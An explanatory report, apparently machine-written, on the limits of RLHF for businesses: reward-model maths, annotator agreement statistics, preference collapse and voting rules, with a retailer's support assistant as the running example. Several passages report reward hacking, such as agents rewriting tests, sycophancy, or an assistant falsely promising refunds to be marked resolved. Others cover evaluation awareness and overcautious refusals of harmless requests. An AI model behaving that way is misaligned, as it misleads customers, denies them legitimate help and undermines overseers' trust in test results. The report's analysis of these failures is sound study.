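# Limits of RLHF for business deployment: reward hacking, annotator disagreement and the gap between tests and use

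## How models are trained on human judgments and sold to businesses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. The developer asks people to compare answers, trains a second model to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with that second model. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. By the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its flaws, RLHF had become the main way to prepare chat models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat for release.

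Businesses now give their customers access to such models. Three limits of the training affect how far a business can rely on them: the people who compare answers disagree with one another, training can raise a model's score without improving its answers, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use.

A retailer might buy access to a language model and use it to build a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month. Customers ask where a parcel is, whether they can return worn shoes, or why a refund has not arrived. The assistant can look up orders, quote the returns policy and issue small refunds without a member of staff. At that volume, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand affects about 50 customers a month, yet someone who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations has roughly an 82% chance of seeing no instance of it.

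### From written examples to a reward model

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Such a model may continue a customer's complaint instead of answering it. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on good answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.

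Good answers take time to write, and for a quality such as tone there is no single correct answer to imitate. People find it easier to compare answers, so in the second stage annotators (people the developer pays or asks to judge answers) mark which they prefer among several answers to the same prompt. Their recorded choices are the preference data. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

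Comparisons show which of two answers an annotator prefers, but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the annotator. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the annotator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them at 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B is worth more on average. A model trained on these comparisons will produce type A.

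The third stage turns the comparisons into a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A buyer can therefore learn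 nothing from a reward score quoted alone.

Suppose a customer of the retailer asks to return shoes a week after the deadline. Answer A offers a goodwill voucher and answer B politely declines. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the formula makes A's score higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to raise its expected score from the reward model. The language model is now called the policy, because it is treated mathematically as a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no new human labels.

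The reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those the annotators saw. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the trained policy has moved. To calculate it, one takes the trained policy's answers and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The coefficient β sets the price of movement. The policy that maximises the whole expression has a simple form:

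new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

An answer that the starting policy almost never gave stays rare unless its score is very high. A smaller β gives the score more weight. Suppose that, in the late-shoes example, the starting policy offers the voucher half the time. With β = 1, the best policy offers it 60% of the time, which happens to match the split among the annotators. With β = 0.1, the lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and the best policy offers the voucher 98% of the time. Training that works correctly can therefore turn a modest majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour.

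For a real model, developers approach this optimum with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. They don't calculate it directly because that would mean summing over every possible answer.

The early results explain why the method spread. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The lower rate was still higher than a retailer would accept from its support staff.

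### Other sources of the training signal

Developers have since changed nearly every part of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward. An answer's reward then equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. The resulting formula for human preferences contains only the policy and its starting point, and the developer can fit it to preference data as an ordinary classification problem.

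In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The change is limited for a buyer because DPO relies on the same comparisons and the same assumption about how scores produce them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that DPO and related methods remain prone to overoptimisation, which means continuing to train after rising scores stop bringing better answers.

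AI feedback replaces the annotators with another language model. In Constitutional AI, an influential version from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. An AI evaluator then chooses between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human preference data. This costs far less, and Liu and colleagues cite results in which it matched RLHF on summarisation and dialogue. But the policy is now trained to match one model's approximation of human judgment, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy inherits the evaluator's blind spots. How often people reject AI feedback varies widely with the task. Casper and colleagues cite two experiments in which the rejection rate reached 10% and 46%.

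An automatic grader is a program or model that scores outputs without a person, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code or a judging model that applies a list of criteria. When the grader is a fixed check with a definite answer, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost almost nothing to run and return the same score every time. A learned reward model, by contrast, has gaps that a policy can learn to exploit. The guide also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. For example, a program can confirm that the retailer's assistant refunded the price on the order, but not that it treated an upset customer decently.

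Fixed checks are narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning behind it. Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it. Researchers are still working out how to combine the two. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) observe in *G3PO* that developers rarely go beyond a weighted sum of the two signals. They propose ranking answers by correctness first and preference second.

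Current products combine several of these signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection" and reinforcement learning with both model-based and deterministic graders. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

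The evidence on these products therefore has to be sorted by which part of training it concerns. Studies of agreement among annotators, and of training against a reward model, concern RLHF itself. Reports of agents that edit the tests or search for the answer file concern reinforcement learning against automatic graders, and perfect agreement among annotators would not prevent that behavior. Measurements of a finished product reflect all of its training combined, and outsiders can seldom trace a fault to one part of it.

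### What the business receives

The retailer buys access to a model that has already been trained. It then adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), connections to tools such as the order database, and its own documents, all of which can change the model's behaviour substantially. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Llama 2's chat models and Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, apparently because of the word, and attributes such refusals to the deployment settings as well as the training. A retailer can cause similar refusals by writing an overly cautious system prompt.

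The product name does not always identify the model that answers. Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with classifiers that route some requests to other Claude models. In a test of browser use with planted attacks, 11% of attempts fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% to Claude Opus 5. Questions about parcels should trigger these classifiers far less often than deliberate attacks do, but the retailer would need to check its own traffic to confirm this.

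Buyers usually cannot see the preference data. The training sections of Anthropic's system card give the broad types of data and the company's standards for treating crowd workers, but not the number of annotators, their instructions or how often they agreed. OpenAI's published summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content gives quantities in wide bands, such as "more than 1 million hours" of audio. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of the earlier Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

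Casper and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers disclose much more, at least to auditors: how they chose and trained annotators, how they selected the examples, how they checked consistency, and whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise. A retailer can ask a vendor these questions but should expect to judge the assistant without full answers.

### Three limits on what the training can deliver

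The same survey offers a way to judge which problems a vendor might fix. It calls a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if the remedy would have to be another method or a safeguard outside the training. The survey acknowledges that this line is soft, and its list of problems is historical because it predates the heavy use of automatic graders. The division is still useful because money and care can reduce only part of each of the three limits.

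In the early projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed, agreement rates among annotators ranged from 63% to 77%. Some disagreement comes from haste or inattention, which developers can reduce with better instructions, pay and checking. Some reflects real differences in what people value, as with the voucher for the late shoes. The survey classes representing a diverse society with a single reward function as a fundamental problem, because the usual methods treat dissent as noise and favor the majority view. For the retailer, a further difficulty is that this view comes from annotators, who may never have worked in a shop or waited for a refund. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in their own work, where annotators had to guess what a customer had wanted from the prompt alone.

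The score is only a proxy for what the developer or user wants, and a policy can earn a high score in ways that defeat its purpose, which is called reward hacking. Reward models learn what annotators approved of, which may differ from what would have helped them. For example, annotators may approve a confident wrong answer that they cannot check. Wang and colleagues associate RLHF with padding, showy formatting and sycophancy, meaning answers that please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In agents that use tools, they find more blatant forms of reward hacking, such as rewriting the tests. If the retailer's assistant were trained to increase the share of conversations marked as resolved, it could do so by telling customers that a refund was on its way, whether or not that was true. Better reward models make such failures less common, but Casper and colleagues still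 consider reward hacking a fundamental problem because strongly optimising any imperfect proxy tends to exploit its errors.

The deployment gap is the difference between a model's behaviour in training or testing and its behaviour in real use. According to the survey, even perfectly correct rewards would not close this gap, because the situations a model meets in use can always differ from those it trained on. Developers can narrow the gap by choosing examples closer to real use, but they cannot foresee every use. Anthropic states that its alignment tests focus on the model itself, with a variety of system prompts, rather than on particular products such as the Claude app. The retailer's assistant differs even more from what Anthropic tested, because it has its own instructions, its own order database, and customers who send half an order number and a photograph of a torn box. Some models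 also show evaluation awareness, an ability to tell that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The retailer, unlike its vendor, holds the customer conversations in which the gap would show.

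## Measuring how far annotators agree

The agreement rates of 63% to 77% in early RLHF projects are hard to judge on their own, because two people picking between two answers at random would agree half the time. The projects also compared different groups of people on different tasks. To judge how noisy a vendor's preference data is, a buyer has to ask which statistic the vendor used and which labels went into it.

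### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it makes no allowance for guessing. Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator chose labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two of the retailer's staff compare 100 pairs of support answers. Each picks answer A half the time, and they agree on 73 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82% agreement, or from 0.29 to 0.63 in kappa.

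Kappa misleads when one label is rare. Suppose the same staff flag answers that wrongly promise a refund, and each mislabels 5% of answers at random. They will agree on 90.5% of answers however common the false promises are. If half the answers contain one, kappa is 0.81. If only 2% do, kappa drops to 0.25, although the staff's error rate is the same. For this reason, *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) considers kappa together with percentage agreement and another coefficient.

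When annotators use a graded scale, researchers often report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted into a percentage.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha can be used with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two ratings. Like kappa, it can differ sharply from the raw percentage. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists a text-labelling task with 98.7% pairwise agreement and an alpha of 0.869. Those two figures imply that chance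 would have produced about 90% agreement.

Alpha also looks poor when the items are all alike. If two annotators give every answer a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and choose between those scores independently, their alpha is about zero even though they never differ by more than a point.

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are correct. In tests for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data automatically, language models acting as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people agreed close to 80% of the time. The models' higher agreement does not show that their labels were more accurate, because models with a shared bias would also agree.

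### What published datasets report

The way a question is asked affects agreement. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they asked for one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of judging images, with five annotators each. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.373 when people compared images directly and 0.306 when researchers derived the comparisons from separate ratings.

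Agreement depends at least as much on how difficult the comparisons are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed together. A developer can therefore raise agreement by choosing easier pairs, even if the annotators get no better.

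The largest differences in measured agreement come from filtering. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five preferences per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Weighted kappa on the raw labels was 0.489. They then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which those three differed by more than two points. For example, they would drop a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels span four points. This filtering raised kappa to 0.843 without any annotator changing a label, and removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878.

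*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise in agreement on helpfulness ratings, from 0.465 to 0.791. Some of the rise came from clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators, but the researchers and their vendor also excluded about half of all annotations.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual labels from HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, without removing disagreements between annotators. The table shows its results alongside figures from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

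| Dataset | Source | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Separate annotators who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness, 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 examples | about 63% |
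| MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | Four annotators per pair | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zhang and colleagues | Three to five per pair, all labels kept | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Three to five per pair, before filtering | weighted kappa 0.489 |
| TaP, 2025 | *TaP* | People, 300 samples | close to 80% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Closest three of three to five, disputed pairs removed | weighted kappa 0.890 |
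| Image preferences, 2026 | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Five per pair | Fleiss' kappa 0.373 |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable. The two HelpSteer2 figures differ partly because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate ratings, while the 0.489 comes from direct comparisons. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference mostly reflects the removal of labels that failed a test of agreement, although stricter recruitment may also have raised it. Screening annotators does not guarantee higher agreement. The second InstructGPT group took no screening test but agreed more often than the group that had passed one.

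### The ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy

Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it prefers the answer that an annotator chose. Noisy labels limit this score even for a perfect model. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that each annotator identifies it with probability q, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 73% of the time, then

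q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

Each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model always prefers the better answer, so it matches a single annotator's label only when that annotator is right, or about 84% of the time.

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% for annotators left out of training. Because annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match about 84% of their choices. Annotators' mistakes would therefore explain about 16 of the 28 points by which the first score falls short of 100%. Under the same assumptions, the reward models preferred the better answer about 83% of the time, making them roughly as reliable as one annotator.

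A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree, because the model learns from many people and can average out their mistakes. This is consistent with Anthropic's early data, in which the largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who had supplied the labels.

A vendor may quote a score above the ceiling, usually because the test uses different labels. For example, a label chosen by the majority of three annotators is right about 93% of the time if each annotator is right 84% of the time. Some tests also contain much clearer pairs. The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs include correct and incorrect solutions to maths and coding problems. Wang and colleagues later criticised that benchmark because its preferred maths answers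 put the result in a box and its rejected ones did not, so a reward model could pass those items by recognising the format.

The 84% ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators make more errors on pairs whose scores are close. If annotators guess on half the pairs and agree 96% of the time on the rest, overall agreement is still 73%, but the ceiling falls to about 74%. Shared mistakes raise the ceiling, because a reward model can learn them and match the labels more often. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

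A more basic problem arises if disagreement is not error. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 84% of customers prefer one and 16% prefer the other. Annotators drawn from those customers would agree 73% of the time, and a reward model that always scored the majority's choice higher would match 84% of single labels. The figures would be the same if 16% of labels were mistakes, but here every label is a real preference. Collecting more labels would establish the majority's view more firmly without serving the minority any better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than annotators' errors, explain most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

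Majority votes also don't reveal whether annotators are inconsistent or have stable differences in preference. In the summarisation project, replacing one label with the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce about 78%, but so would a population with stable preferences split 83 to 17. To distinguish the two, a developer has to ask the same person the same question again.

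### Whether the labels record preferences at all

The few studies that ask annotators the same question twice give mixed results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, but the annotators still disagreed with one another, with an alpha of only 0.33 to 0.61. In contrast, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

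People may also fail to notice when their choice has been swapped. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants compared AI answers, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer four times for each person. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so missing a swap does not prove that they had no preference.

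Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should examine this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task demands it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
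- A constructed preference forms on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. It is suitable for training.

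The four consistency checks test whether an annotator answers consistently over time, when the wording changes, when the order changes, and across different items that concern the same value. They detect only instability, so an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" will pass all four.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 44 of those 136 pairs involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The team sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the team selected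 the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common each type is in the whole dataset. The sorting also relied on the team's judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 70.8% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent, which is a narrow base for general conclusions.

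The paper's best-known figures come from a third analysis, which uses no repeated items. The team measured how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. They then simulated panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict on each prompt. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points.

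The 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave harsher ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing either half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. The appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, so part of the effect may come from changing who is on the panel. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of consistency, since an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will give varied ratings. The result still gives a buyer reason to ask about filtering, because removing annotators can make the labels systematically stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering would also produce a better reward model.

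Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's choices are often stable when one answer is clearly better, and direct their criticism mainly at judgments that are ambiguous or depend on values. A small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports this distinction. When ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days, choices they had marked "much better" were more consistent than those marked "slightly better", and the paper used only the "much better" choices to test models. The retailer can probably rely on annotators' labels for whether an answer addresses the customer's question, but less so for whether a late return deserves a goodwill voucher.

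Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that an unstable choice can be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. They object to treating that person's label like one from someone who has no view, or whose answer depends on the order in which the options appear.

### What to ask a vendor

A buyer should first check who the annotators were. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people in the United States, who were not expected to know programming or languages other than English. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions and required relevant degrees or work experience for technical subjects. At one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. The retailer might ask whether any annotators had dealt with customer complaints.

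A developer can measure agreement only if more than one person labelled each item. If several people did, the buyer should ask for agreement figures calculated before filtering, with a separate figure for each quality. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), for example, pooling all the qualities produced a higher kappa than the average of the separate figures, because differences between the qualities themselves added to the pooled statistic.

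Finally, the buyer should ask whether annotators saw any items twice, because without repeats the vendor cannot tell whether annotators disagree with one another consistently or are inconsistent in their own choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before an item is repeated. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. If annotators agree with one another only 73% of the time but repeat their own choices 95% of the time, they hold different views or understand the question differently. If they repeat their own choices only 75% of the time, most of the disagreement is inconsistency.

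## Choosing a rule for annotators who disagree

If annotators hold different views and label consistently with them, better labeling will not make them agree. The developer then needs a rule for combining their preferences in one model. The standard training formulas contain such a rule, even if nobody chose it.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues searched MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for pairs of answers on which annotators took opposite sides. They left out pairs where every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately, so a one-point difference counted as slight. They found such disagreement in 39% of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000.

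The team then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
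| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it cannot do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or how to read a vague prompt. Annotators also disagreed over answers with errors, because some missed the errors or thought them unimportant. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers who sorted the disagreements agreed only moderately with one another. The refusal rows probably differ so much because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Questions about parcels should lead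 to few refusals, so the retailer's annotators would mostly disagree about length, format and what the customer meant.

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers closer scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley-Terry reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On MultiPref, a model trained on one combined label per pair gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning where annotators agreed, and 80% where they were divided. For a model trained on every annotator's label separately, the figures were 67% and 66%. The extra labels made the model less confident on both kinds of pair without helping it distinguish them. On HelpSteer2, the divided pairs did get slightly closer scores, with 72% against 75% for the model trained on combined labels.

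### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers

Suppose that 60% of the retailer's customers prefer short answers to delivery questions and 40% prefer long ones, and that the annotators reflect this split exactly. The short answer therefore gets the same lead as the voucher for the late shoes, ln(1.5) or about 0.41, and the best policy gives

odds of short to long = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the model writes the short answer 98% of the time, just as it offered the voucher. In 50,000 conversations of this kind, it would write about 850 long answers, although 20,000 customers wanted one.

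Every label was correct, and so was the reward model, whose lead of 0.41 converts back into exactly 60%. The minority disappears at the next step, because reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase its reward, not to preserve the 60/40 split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, as the KL penalty approaches zero, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that real cases could be worse than this example. If the reward model gave the short answer 80%, as theirs did on average for the favoured answer in divided pairs, the odds in favour of the short answer would be about a million to one.

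Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that the policy reproduces the annotators' split only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal odds. But when they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually made one answer far more probable than the other, perhaps because the two differed in length. If the retailer's starting model wrote long answers nine times in ten, the same customer preferences would produce short answers only 14% of the time after training with β = 1, but 86% of the time with β = 0.1.

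Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for varying its answers, so that the best policy matches the preference proportions implied by the reward model. Their first version made one small model produce near-gibberish, so they limited the new term to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The revised method reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% on one model and 41% on another.

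Matching proportions would not help the retailer, however, because each customer sees only one answer. If the assistant always writes short answers, 60% of customers get what they prefer. If it picks short answers at random 60% of the time, the share falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To please more than 60% of its customers, the retailer has to find out which of them want long answers or write an answer that suits both groups. Matching makes more sense when someone consults a model to learn what people think, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish.

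### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model ranks the possible answers to a prompt by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer's score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

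The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two answers, but may not be when there are three. In the late-shoes example, suppose that 60% of annotators rank the voucher first, a polite refusal second and a curt refusal last. The other 40% think deadlines should hold, and rank the polite refusal first, the curt one second and the voucher last. The voucher beats each refusal by 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. The polite refusal wins 40% of its comparisons with the voucher and all of those with the curt refusal, so it averages 70%, and the reward model ranks it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Without the curt refusal, which nobody ranked first, the voucher would have won, so the ranking depends partly on which answers the developer chose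 to compare.

The voucher's supporters could reverse the result by pretending to prefer the curt refusal to the polite one, which would cut the polite refusal's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have such an incentive to misreport. Crowdworkers rarely gain anything from a retailer's vouchers, but customers do, so the problem would matter more if the retailer trained its assistant on customers' ratings.

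Because comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, a minority with a lot at stake can also lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' comparisons teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which benefits most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

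The retailer's equivalent might be a sentence about free home collection of returns. Suppose 80% of customers rate an answer 5 out of 10 without the sentence and 4 with it, because it gets in their way. The other 20% cannot carry a parcel to a shop, and rate the answer 0 without the sentence and 10 with it. Including it raises the average rating from 4 to 5.2, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average by the trained model's average. If the model always omits the sentence, the ratio is 5.2/4, or 1.3.

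Inconsistent choices can reduce this loss, because people who hardly care choose less predictably than people who care a lot. If customers followed the Bradley-Terry formula on their own ratings, those with a one-point preference would choose the shorter answer only 73% of the time, and its share of all comparisons would fall from 80% to 58%, still a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if everyone always picks the answer they rate higher, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, so the developer has to ask people how much each answer matters to them. But they caution that serving whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous, and a retailer that did so would reward its angriest customers.

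If people's ratings vary only through ordinary noise, scattering around the average in the same way for every answer, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when some answers matter far more to one group than to another.

### What the alternatives cost

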